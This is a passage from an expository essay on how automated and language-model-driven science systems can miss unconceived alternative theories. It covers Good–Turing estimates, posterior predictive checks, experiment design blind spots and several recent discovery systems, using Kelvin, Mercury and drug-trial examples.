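Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is a counterexample. By this argument, confidence in his assumption about conduction should have grown during the thirty years in which nobody suggested that solid rock might flow. In modern physics, the disputed case is string theory, which its supporters often call "the only game in town". The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), considers such arguments valuable but thinks only observations can make a theory reliable.

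Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof shows only that failing to find alternatives gives a theory some support, which may be negligible, and that a large effect requires implausible starting assumptions about the number of rivals. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary assumptions are reasonable in a successful research field. Dawid reasons that if theories of a certain kind keep making correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, since scientists would otherwise have picked the wrong one more often. This helps in particle physics, which had a long run of such predictions. But nineteenth-century physics had also been very successful, and Kelvin was applying one of its best-tested equations when he greatly underestimated the age of the Earth.

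The argument is at least a useful guide to what a system should record. "No alternatives found" means little without an estimate of how often the search would have missed one. Software designers can try to measure this by deleting a known theory and checking whether the system finds it again. If the system uses a language model, the test would underestimate how often it misses theories, because the model has probably read about the deleted one.

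### What long inquiry could show

Ruhmkorff works out how much difference the catch-all makes to a process of elimination. Ruling out a theory frees its probability, which the remaining theories share with the catch-all in proportion to what they already had. Suppose the best theory and the catch-all each start at 30% and several rivals share the other 40%. After experiments have eliminated every rival, the best theory and the catch-all stand at 50% each. In general, the best theory can reach at most

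$$\frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_b) + P(H_c)}$$

where $H_b$ is the best theory and $H_c$ the catch-all. Anyone who thinks that an equally plausible theory is probably missing should give the two about the same probability, and then no amount of elimination can take the best theory much above one half. Passing that limit requires evidence against the catch-all itself.

Ruhmkorff thinks such evidence could accumulate over a very long time. Theories would have to remain stable despite vigorous attempts to replace them, and theories from different fields would have to fit together. We would also need reasons to think that scientists would have found any serious rival, for instance because their institutions funded unpopular research and were not conservative.

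None of these signs is reliable alone. Newton's theory of gravity was stable for more than two centuries even though it was incomplete. In 1893, estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun were consistent with each other, but both were wrong. Stability is more informative if people have seriously tried to overturn a theory, but Stanford doubts that modern science encourages them to.

Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, gives a larger role to agreement between fields. If scientists have good reason to expect two theories to unite, they can exclude any alternative to one that contradicts the evidence for the other, even before anyone has stated that alternative. Evidence could then remove many theories from the catch-all at once. Kelvin similarly used the tides to exclude every theory in which the Earth's interior is fluid, but he wrongly counted convection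 in solid rock among them. Excluding a whole class of unstated theories is therefore reliable only to the extent that the class is described accurately.

Ruhmkorff compares scientists to masons who began a cathedral knowing they would not live to see it finished. While the work is unfinished, he tentatively allows scientists to be more optimistic or more pessimistic about the catch-all than the evidence requires. His reasons are largely practical. People may work less hard on a theory they must regard as probably false, and it takes effort to use a theory all day while withholding belief in it. Software doesn't obviously have either problem, so its designers can't use these reasons to justify an optimistic setting.

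### What repeated sampling can measure

A machine could compress much of this search into days by asking a language model for alternatives thousands of times. It would then need to know when further requests had stopped being worthwhile. One way to judge this is to count the types seen only once, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did with facts in training text. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $N$ is the number of samples so far and $N_1$ the number of types that have appeared exactly once, then

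$$P(\text{next sample is a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a system has sampled 200 hypotheses, and 6 types appeared only once. The chance that the next hypothesis belongs to a new type is about 6/200, or 3%. To see why, imagine that one of the 200, picked at random, came last. It would have been new at that point only if no other sample shared its type, which is true of 6 of the 200.

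The estimate is rough when $N_1$ is this small, and it does not give the number of missing types. The 3% could be three types with a 1% chance each or 30,000 types with a one-in-a-million chance each. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If equations that differ only in their constants count as different types, nearly every sample will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%.

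Above all, the formula assumes that the next sample comes from the same source as the others. If someone had asked Kelvin 200 times to account for the Earth's heat, he would presumably have repeated the few explanations he knew. No type would have appeared only once, so the estimate would have been 0%, even though the theory of flowing rock was still missing. The formula estimates how much of a generator's repertoire has not yet appeared in the samples. It does not cover theories that the generator cannot produce, or almost never produces. The catch-all has to include those theories too, so a system would be wrong to use the 3% as the catch-all's probability.

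Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe a system that decides when to stop sampling in a related way. A small language model proposes equations in batches of five. The program discards those that don't run or make no sense on the data, and groups the rest by structure, ignoring the values of constants. After each batch it calculates the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

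where $q_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. Entropy is zero if every sample has the same structure and grows as the samples spread over more structures. Sampling stops when the entropy changes by less than 0.1 from one batch to the next, or after 20 samples. A larger model then uses the groups to suggest where to experiment, and the program picks points at which the hypotheses disagree most.

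Stable entropy is weaker evidence than it looks. If the first ten samples all have the same structure, the entropy is zero after both batches and sampling ends, so a model that produces only one structure passes the test as quickly as possible. The rule can also end sampling while new structures are still appearing. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the next batch adds four more of the most common structure and one new one. The entropy changes by only about 0.01, but three of the 15 samples are now one of a kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample has a new structure is 20%. The cap of 20 samples can also miss rare structures. One that the model writes once in 50 attempts has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing.

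In the system's favour, it samples again as experiments accumulate, and each new prompt includes the results so far, so a structure that was very unlikely at first may become likely after a surprising measurement. Kabra and colleagues tested the system on simulated enzyme reactions, where it had to recover the form of a hidden law. On the hardest tasks it succeeded 43% of the time, while a method that chose experiments using a fixed library of mechanisms never succeeded. On the easiest tasks the fixed-library method did better, succeeding 78% of the time compared with 56% for the system.

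Those hard tasks involved mechanisms such as cooperative binding, in which one molecule's attachment to an enzyme changes how readily the next attaches. Biochemists have known about cooperative binding for more than a century, so a language model trained on their writing could easily have learned it. Kabra and colleagues define the task as finding a true mechanism already in the space of candidates, and warn that the model's biases may favour well-represented mechanisms over "genuinely novel ones".

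## Tests that can reject every candidate theory at once

For the fair coin, the count of heads alone was enough to reject the 42% theory, even without a rival theory to replace it. If even the leading theories on a list fail such a comparison with the data, a system has reason to distrust the whole list. In the model-building cycle that Kelly and colleagues describe, a modeller whose model fails such a check goes back to revise its assumptions or extend it.

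### Comparing real data with simulated data

The standard version is the posterior predictive check. Take the run of 10,000 tosses that gave 5,050 heads, and a system whose only theories are that the coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. The check has four steps:

1. The system updates as usual, which gives the 60% theory nearly all the probability.
2. It simulates 10,000 tosses, picking one of its theories according to their probabilities, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times.
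3. It summarizes every dataset, real or simulated, by the same number, called a test statistic. Here the number of heads will do.
4. It works out what share of the simulated datasets have a value at least as low as the real one (or as high, if the real value is on the high side).

The result is a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T(y_i^{\text{sim}}) \le T(y)\,\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of simulated datasets, $T$ is the test statistic, and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the simulated counts fall between 5,850 and 6,150. None is as low as 5,050, so $p$ is zero and both theories fail together.

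With less data, updating can make a false theory look nearly certain before the check can reject it. If 100 tosses give 56 heads, updating puts the 60% theory at 99.2%, but such a coin gives 56 heads or fewer about 24% of the time, so the theory easily passes the check.

The choice of statistic matters too. Suppose the candidate theories cover every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 100%, but the real coin is sticky, so that each toss has an 80% chance of repeating the last one. In 100 tosses it gives 50 heads. The number of heads can't reveal a problem, because the system used it to choose the bias, but the number of switches between heads and tails can. Simulated coins with the chosen bias switch about 49 times and hardly ever fewer than 30, while the sticky coin switches about 20 times. Counting switches therefore rejects infinitely many theories at once, since they all assume that tosses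 are independent, but someone has to think of using that test.

A classifier can find such a difference without being told what to look for. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a test in which a program learns to tell real data from simulated data. For the sticky coin, one could cut 10,000 tosses into 1,000 strings of ten, simulate another 1,000 strings from the theory, train the classifier on half of each set and test it on the rest. If the theory were right, the classifier would label about 500 of the 1,000 test strings correctly, give or take 16. With the sticky coin, the best possible classifier would label about 830 correctly. A classifier's accuracy does not measure how wrong the theory is, because a tiny difference can be enough for near-perfect sorting, and a poorly trained classifier may miss a large difference.

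### New conditions and known answers

Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they held back. This catches a model that has merely memorized its examples, but the held-back data come from the same conditions as the rest. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend also splitting the data along physical boundaries, such as by energy or by experiment. If an astronomer fits a theory of gravity to the outer planets and tests it on Mercury, the theory has to work where gravity is stronger. In a random split, observations of Mercury would appear in both sets, and a flexible model could fit its peculiarities.

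A closure test checks a method of analysis by running the whole analysis on artificial data generated from a chosen law and seeing whether it recovers that law. The two-theory coin system would pass, because it quickly settles on the 60% theory when the data come from a simulated 60% coin. Passing shows that the system works when the true theory is one of its candidates.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest a more demanding use, in which researchers generate data under several different laws to learn how large a departure the analysis would miss. For the coin system, that would mean giving it a fair coin and seeing whether the predictive check fails. Ma and colleagues ran a test of this sort with 200 simulated environments whose true mechanism the system could not express. Such tests still cover only omissions that the testers have thought of.

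### What the tests miss

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often checks of this kind catch a known error. They compared correct versions of 200 statistical programs with versions that ran without trouble but contained a deliberate mistake, such as using a bell curve to model data with many outliers.

| Check | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
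|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration, a relative of the closure test | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Several checks, no other model | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search through standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The calibration test generates its data from the program's own assumptions, so it flagged wrong programs no more often than correct ones. A research system cannot use the method in the last row because the system would already need to know the answer. The 78% rate depends on the library containing something better than the model under test. All the mistakes were well known to statisticians, so detection rates could be much lower for mechanisms nobody has conceived of.

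No test can detect every flaw in a theory. To keep false alarms rare, a test must reject only a small share of the datasets a correct theory could produce, and its designer chooses which ones. A test that counts switches between heads and tails would pass a coin that behaves oddly only on every hundredth toss. Vague theories are also hard to reject. If a theory allows for any number of heads, no count can contradict it. Xu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when a program treated differences between groups as extra scatter, which sometimes widened its predictions enough to cover the data.

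No such test could have rejected Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He adjusted one unknown, the age, to match one number, the average temperature gradient, so the conduction theory fitted perfectly.

Running many tests catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of failing a correct theory, at least one will fail it 64% of the time. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight. At the same 5% threshold, about a hundred would look like discoveries even if there were nothing to find. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real problems harder to detect. Other methods adjust the threshold as results come in, but their guarantees no longer hold if, for example, a language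 model has accidentally trained on the data reserved for testing. People can also keep adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they expect, so physicists often hide the final result from themselves until the checks are finished.

### Failed tests in physics

To avoid false alarms, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, when the data are so far from the accepted theory's prediction that chance alone would produce a departure that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that many anomalies of three and even four sigma have disappeared as data accumulated.

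In a famous case from 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider saw more pairs of photons than expected at one particular energy. The excess reached 3.9 sigma, which means that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large at that energy about 1 time in 21,000. But the physicists would have been just as interested in an excess at any other energy. Accounting for all the places they had looked reduced the significance to about 2.1 sigma, or 1 in 56. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess, but it disappeared in the next year's data.

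The rule protects only against chance. In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced a swirling pattern in the oldest light in the universe and interpreted it as a trace of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. The pattern was real and exceeded five sigma, but dust in our galaxy could account for it. In 2011, neutrinos in the OPERA experiment seemed to travel faster than light, arriving about 60 nanoseconds early on a journey of 730 kilometres. That was a six-sigma result, caused by a loose optical cable. In both cases the test correctly showed that the analysis was missing something, but what was missing had nothing to do with relativity or the early universe.

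Astronomers have not yet found the source of the Hubble tension, a disagreement between the universe's expansion rate as derived from early and late cosmic data. The cosmic microwave background is light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The standard cosmological model, fitted to the Planck satellite's map of this light, predicts a current expansion rate of 67.4 ± 0.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years). A team led by Riess measured the rate with supernovae and got 73.0 ± 1.0, a difference of about five sigma. Wendy Freedman's team, which also used supernovae but calibrated their distances differently, reported about 70 in 2025, with an uncertainty wide enough to be compatible with both. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat new physics and an uncontrolled error as possible explanations. An automated system could have detected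 the mismatch years ago without knowing which part of the model or the measurements to change.

A mismatch between theory and observation reveals little about its cause, as the orbits of Uranus and Mercury show. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path by more than an arcminute, about a thirtieth of the Moon's width. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the calculated position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's elliptical orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by an amount now put at 43 arcseconds a century. He proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan and searched for over several decades, but it does not exist. In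 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting anything.

Le Verrier's reasoning was equally good both times. A hidden planet was a sensible guess about Mercury because the same guess had just succeeded with Uranus. It also gave observers a place to look, and their failure to find the planet was the evidence against it.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the misfit in Mercury's orbit would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. A program searching for formulas might well have stopped there, without finding that spacetime is curved. Observations of the Moon later ruled the change out. Splitting data along physical boundaries, such as fitting a formula to Mercury's orbit and testing it on the Moon's, is meant to catch this kind of error.

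### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in systems it had not seen with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

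They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and had it predict the force elsewhere. To see what law these predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression on five samples of solar systems. The correct answer was

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and in three of the five the force did not depend on distance at all. The task was feasible, because a simple model that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

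These formulas describe how the network generalized to a new task, not necessarily what it computes when it predicts an orbit. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, and that Newton's ideas carried over to others. A test on orbits alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network initially treated as unrelated symbols, like words. Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two positions, the network's internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). With 100, it instead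 encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit, and the force less precisely (about 0.9).

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by prediction error would have picked the network with the poorer representation of force. Liu's team chose the limit of two recent positions because they knew Newton's equations need no more. They also knew to look for force inside the network. A system studying an unknown law would not know either of these things.

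In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026), language-model agents built simulations of devices from descriptions and measurements. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched the data to within 1.03 times the sensor noise and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. Yet in one run, the simulated motor delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy while drawing only 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy. The agent had separately fitted two numbers that must be equal in a real motor, and errors elsewhere in the model compensated for the difference. More measurements of the same kind could not have exposed the problem, but comparing the energy drawn with the energy delivered exposed it immediately. This check worked because physicists already trust conservation of energy, and the model would have passed in a field without such a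 law.

### Language models as critics

Researchers have also begun to automate the choice of what to check. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a statistical model and a description of the dataset, then writes short programs that each compute a test statistic. The system calculates p-values for these statistics from simulated data, corrects them for the number of tests and reports only the significant failures.

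In one trial of CriticAL, radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on whether the measurement came from the basement, but the model being criticized left out the basement factor. Five of the 20 criticisms were statistically significant, and four of those identified the missing factor. A language model that criticized the same model without the statistical test gave generic advice, which led to revisions with irrelevant variables. On real datasets, CriticAL's criticisms helped another language model clearly improve on human-written models in 82% of cases. But CriticAL's critic did not see the data, and on one dataset it missed that the model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

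Discovery systems now include such critics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes Box's LOOP, in which one language model writes a statistical program and another inspects its fit and suggests revisions. *auto-psych* (2026), a system for research on human behaviour, instructs its critic to choose statistics before running them, to keep it from searching for a low p-value. If the same language model is both proposer and critic, though, it may well overlook the same things in both roles.

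In a study by Xu and colleagues, feedback affected how often language models repaired faulty programs. The models fixed 36% with no information about what was wrong, 46% when they received the results of the statistical checks, and 27% when they were told only that the program had passed its software tests. Hearing only that the program had passed lowered the repair rate because it discouraged the models from changing anything.

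Agents also fail to act on easy checks. In Frochte and Schmidt's study, 46 agent runs produced models that could be graded but failed on behaviour, and 40 of these models also fit poorly to the data used to build them. The task stated the noise level, so one division was enough to detect the poor fit. About half of the reports mentioned the deviation, but the agents delivered the models anyway. In a follow-up, giving agents an explicit threshold led them to compare their results with it, and more models passed.

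The newest models do better. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) gave agents a simulator of heat flowing through a plate and asked them to measure the plate's properties and give a range for each that they were 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator left out part of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. In one example, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low, and the only clue was a pattern in the remaining errors.

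At default settings, the stated ranges contained the true value 99% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and between 20% and 62% for the seven other models. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of those seven, named the missing physics in 35% of runs, compared with 66% for Astra and 89% for Fable. But the current Claude models and Astra predicted a further measurement within their stated range every time, so testing predictions would not have exposed Opus's errors. Most models chose the right simulator from a menu but often failed to notice when every option was wrong, although only three tasks tested this.

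Astra's results were often right even when its diagnosis was not. When the plate lost heat through its sides, Astra identified the cause in only one of 33 runs. But it tended to choose experiments where the flawed simulator was accurate, such as heating the plate gently. This is good practice for measuring conductivity but a poor way to discover what the simulator lacks, because the missing physics has little effect under those conditions.

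## Choosing experiments that can show a missing mechanism

A research system that uses a formula to choose its experiments can overlook a missing mechanism, much as GPT-6 Astra did when it heated the plate gently. It might pick the experiment for which its theories' predictions differ most, or the one that should reveal most about an unknown quantity. Both rules are sensible if one of the theories is true. But if all the theories leave out the same mechanism, they may predict the same result for the experiment that would expose it, and then neither rule gives the system a reason to run that experiment.

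### An experiment that looks worthless

Ma and colleagues prove this with an abstract example of two experiments, restated here as a drug trial. Suppose a system's theory is that a drug changes patients' blood pressure by an unknown average amount $\theta$, and a placebo changes it by an average of zero. Individual results scatter around the average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In reality, blood pressure changes on the placebo by an average of $\Delta$. The theory can match the drug group's average perfectly, because $\theta$ can take any value, but it is wrong about the placebo group.

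The system tests one patient at a time and always chooses the treatment that should reveal most about $\theta$. The expected information from giving a patient the drug is

$$I_{\text{drug}} = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_n}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $v_n$ is the variance of the system's estimate of $\theta$ after $n$ patients. If that variance starts at $\sigma^2$, the first patient is worth 0.35 units of information and the 101st is worth 0.005. The value keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Giving a patient the placebo is worth exactly zero, because under the theory the result doesn't depend on $\theta$. The system therefore gives every patient the drug. Its estimate of $\theta$ becomes ever more precise, and it never learns that a placebo changes blood pressure too.

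Choosing experiments by disagreement fails for the same reason, since versions of the theory with different values of $\theta$ all predict no change on the placebo. Similarly, Kelvin's theory treated the rate at which rock flows as zero, so within the theory no measurement of that rate could have narrowed his estimate of the Earth's age.

The proof applies to a rule that looks only one step ahead and never experiments at random. If the system tossed a coin between drug and placebo for one patient in ten, it would have an 81% chance of giving at least one placebo in the first 32 patients. Randomizing a few assignments is therefore a useful safeguard, although a single placebo result may be weak evidence if $\Delta$ is small.

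Other researchers have studied how a wrong model distorts the choice of experiments. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) considers models that cannot match the true output with any parameter values. Ma and colleagues cite it for the finding that such a model can lead a system to over-sample the regions it already treats as informative. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing the design that does best against the worst change an imaginary opponent could make to the model within a fixed limit. This protects against experiments the model overrates but does not help with those it underrates, because the opponent can always leave the model unchanged. A placebo patient has no value under the unchanged model, so it has none in the worst case either.

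*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more general measure of how badly a model fits. Experiments chosen this way tend to beat those chosen by the standard method when the model is wrong, and can do about as well when it is right.

### Random and targeted experiments

If targeted experiments have this blind spot, a system might do better to choose experiments at random. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested this in a simulated research loop. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was fitted to the behaviour of four computer models of human cognition over 50 rounds of ten experiments. Random choice usually beat targeted choice, apparently because the targeted methods sampled too narrow a range of conditions. One targeted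 method, which selected conditions where the regression's error was likely to be largest, beat random choice on decisions between gambles but did worse on sorting objects into categories.

Éltető, Daw and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *ATLAS*. Their system had to work out a hidden learning algorithm from its behaviour, and it chose the experiments on which its candidate models disagreed most. This method needed roughly a tenth as many experiments as random choice to find strong models, and it also worked better than using experiments designed by experts.

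The variety of the candidates may explain much of the difference. Éltető's team used small neural networks that could represent many different algorithms, while the disagreement method in Musslick's study compared only two regressions, one with interactions between factors and one without. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues argue that an automated system can explore usefully without scientific taste, as long as its candidates are diverse and it can run them. But diversity helps reveal a missing mechanism only if at least some candidates include that mechanism.

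### Testing a whole class of theories at once

Ma and colleagues designed their system to look for missing mechanisms. It works with a model class, the set of all theories that share a structure but differ in their parameter values. In each round, it considers changes to that structure and looks for an experiment that would show whether a change is necessary.

The possible changes, called typed structural edits, come from a fixed grammar. An edit can let two variables interact, make a response level off, add an outside force, or let past states affect the present. It can also add one hidden variable or change how the measurements relate to the underlying state. The system can combine up to three edits or leave the class unchanged. In a standard round, it considers 16 candidates, including irrelevant ones, and evaluates 32 experiments for each.

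To score a pair, the system asks how well the current class could imitate the edited theory's predictions:

$$J(w) = \min_{\theta} \sum_{e} w(e)\, D\big(q(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid e)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the edited theory's prediction, $P_\theta$ is the current class with parameters $\theta$, $w(e)$ is the share of the data from experiment $e$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimum is outside the sum, so a single set of parameters has to fit all the experiments.

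Suppose another theory holds that a drug has the same average effect $\theta$ on men and women, but the true averages differ by $\Delta = 2\sigma$. If a trial includes only men, some value of $\theta$ fits them perfectly, and the same is true of a trial with only women. If a share $w$ of the patients are women, the best single value is a weighted average of the two effects, and the misfit that remains is

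$$J(w) = w(1-w)\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} = 2w(1-w)$$

This is zero if all the patients are the same sex, 0.18 if one in ten is a woman, and 0.5, its maximum, if half are women. Neither group contradicts the theory by itself.

### Evidence that a system can check at any time

A high score shows where the current class might fail. To find out whether it does fail, the system needs real results, and it needs a test that it can repeat after each one. Ordinary tests don't allow this. Someone who applies a 5% test to a fair coin after every toss, and stops at the first rejection, will eventually reject the fair coin. Ma and colleagues use a ratio that avoids the problem:

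$$E_n = \frac{\prod_{s=1}^{n} q_s(y_s)}{\max_{\theta} \prod_{s=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_s)}$$

The numerator is the product of the probabilities that an alternative theory assigned to the results $y_1$ to $y_n$. The system must fix each prediction before it sees the result. The denominator is the probability of the same results under the current class, with parameters chosen afterward to fit them best.

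To see why this works, suppose the current class contains only a fair coin, and the alternative is that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, these factors average to 1, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, the ratio tends to grow, and it passes 40 after roughly 183 tosses. When a class has adjustable parameters, using the best fit in the denominator can't make the ratio larger than the true parameter values would, so the limit still holds.

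The system rejects its first class when the evidence ratio reaches 40. The threshold rises to 120 for the second class, 240 for the third and so on, which keeps the chance of ever rejecting a correct class at or below 5%. A revised class may use all the old data to set its parameters, but its evidence ratio starts again with new results, so an edit's fit to old data does not count as a successful prediction. If the system rejects a class and none of its edits then gains enough support, it reports that its library is insufficient.

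The score $J$ also gives a rough estimate of how many results a rejection takes, because it is about how much the logarithm of the ratio grows with each result if the alternative is accurate. For the ratio to reach 40, its logarithm must reach $\log 40 \approx 3.7$. With equal numbers of men and women, this takes about 3.7/0.5 ≈ 7.4 patients. Simulations took 1.12 to 1.28 times as many, or eight or nine patients. If only one patient in ten were a woman, it would take about 20, and a trial of one sex would never reach 40. The placebo example is easier because the theory fixes its prediction at zero. If $\Delta$ is again $2\sigma$, each placebo patient adds about 2 to the logarithm, so about two of them would be enough to reject a theory that any number of drug patients would not reject.

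### What happened in the simulated environments

Ma and colleagues trained the system on 2,000 simulated environments and tested it on 400 others, with up to 32 experiments in each. A method succeeded only if it recovered the exact mechanism that the starting class lacked.

| Method | Mechanism recovered | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and experiment chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 |
| Same evidence test, edit and experiment chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
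| Large fixed library of mechanisms | 77.0% | 26.8 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 76.3% | 23.8 |
| Revision whenever errors are large | 62.0% | 25.1 |
| Experiments on which candidates disagree | 57.8% | 28.7 |
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 |

Choosing experiments on which the theories disagreed worked better here than spreading experiments evenly, so theories can still help choose experiments despite the blind spot in the drug example. Choosing the edit and experiment together did better still, reaching 89.5% with 32 experiments, while the best competing method reached 87.5% with 64. It was also more efficient than searching the large library, fitting 46 candidate models per environment instead of 422.

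The 200 environments with a mechanism outside the grammar included cases of sudden switching and of hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on the path it took to its present state. Three of the methods Ma's team compared used similar tests but chose experiments differently:

| Choice of experiments | Rejected the current class | Reported an insufficient library | Endorsed a wrong model |
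|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the edit | 92.5% | 88% | 5.5% |
| Separately from the edit | 88% | 70% | 14% |
| Spread evenly | 69% | 42% | 31% |

Even a good test is therefore of limited use when the experiments are poorly chosen. The results also suggest that an incorrect edit can be useful. Every edit the system could propose here was wrong, but the edits still led it to conditions in which the current class failed.

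Ma's team then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Recovery fell from 89.5% to 70.5% when the score allowed different parameters for each experiment. In the trial of men and women, this would mean fitting each sex separately, which would hide the contradiction. Without training, recovery was 78.8%.

Recovery fell furthest, to 62%, when the system revised its theory in response to residuals (the differences between predictions and measurements) alone. Residuals can be large by chance when a theory is right, and this version made unnecessary changes in 6.8% of cases where the original class was adequate, compared with 1.9% for the full method. Residuals can also be small when a theory is wrong. In one environment, the response rose in proportion to the input at first and then levelled off, so a straight line fitted the early data almost perfectly. The full method tried an input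 2.6 times beyond the range of those data, where the line no longer fitted.

Taking more measurements within each experiment helped much less. Doubling them from 64 to 128 raised recovery by about one percentage point for the strongest methods.

When the starting class was adequate, the evidence test rejected it in 2.1% of cases, close to the 2.5% it allows for a first class. But when the missing mechanism had only a weak effect, the test failed to reject the wrong class about a fifth of the time. Some mechanisms produced identical observations. When three or more were indistinguishable, the system found an equivalent mechanism 94% of the time but the exact one only 34% of the time. Lorentz's and Einstein's equations also predicted the same observations, so better-chosen measurements of space and time would not have distinguished them.

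### Adding principles after surprises

*Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes PiEvo, which uses a language model to write its theories and so doesn't need a fixed grammar. The theories are general principles in ordinary language, such as a statement of which physical effect makes a tiny metal helix respond strongly to twisted light. PiEvo uses each principle to predict experimental results, then chooses experiments that balance a good expected result against information about which principle is right.

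After each experiment, PiEvo calculates an anomaly score under its most probable principle:

$$S = 1 - e^{-|z|}$$

where $z$ is the prediction error divided by the error one would expect. An error twice the expected size scores 0.86. When scores pass a threshold, the language model proposes a new principle to explain the anomalies. PiEvo recalculates its beliefs from all the evidence so far, and it adopts the new principle only if that principle explains the evidence better.

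PiEvo thus treats the failure of its leading principle as a sign that its whole list is inadequate, although another principle already on the list might explain the result. The score also has no built-in limit on false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9 and normally distributed errors, a correct principle would trigger at least one alarm in 40% of 24-experiment runs. But false alarms do less harm here than in Ma's system, because the old principles remain on the list and the new one has to compete with them.

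In the helix design task, PiEvo's best designs averaged 96.4% of the theoretical maximum response. When Pu and colleagues stopped it from adding principles, the average fell to 85.9%. New principles evidently helped it find better designs, but a false principle can also lead to a good design, and only 43% of the principles on this task met a low standard of predictive accuracy. In a separate study of a single helix, PiEvo attributed the effect to interference between two patterns of electric current and charge, and the researchers' detailed simulation supported this explanation.

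Pu and colleagues also prove that PiEvo eventually concentrates its belief on the best principle. The proof assumes that each time the system asks the language model for a principle, the model has at least some fixed probability of proposing an adequate one. If that probability is 1% and the system asks every five experiments, the expected wait could be as long as 500 experiments. PiEvo had only 24 in the main tests. The guarantee doesn't apply if the model, like Galton and Weismann, can't come up with an adequate principle.

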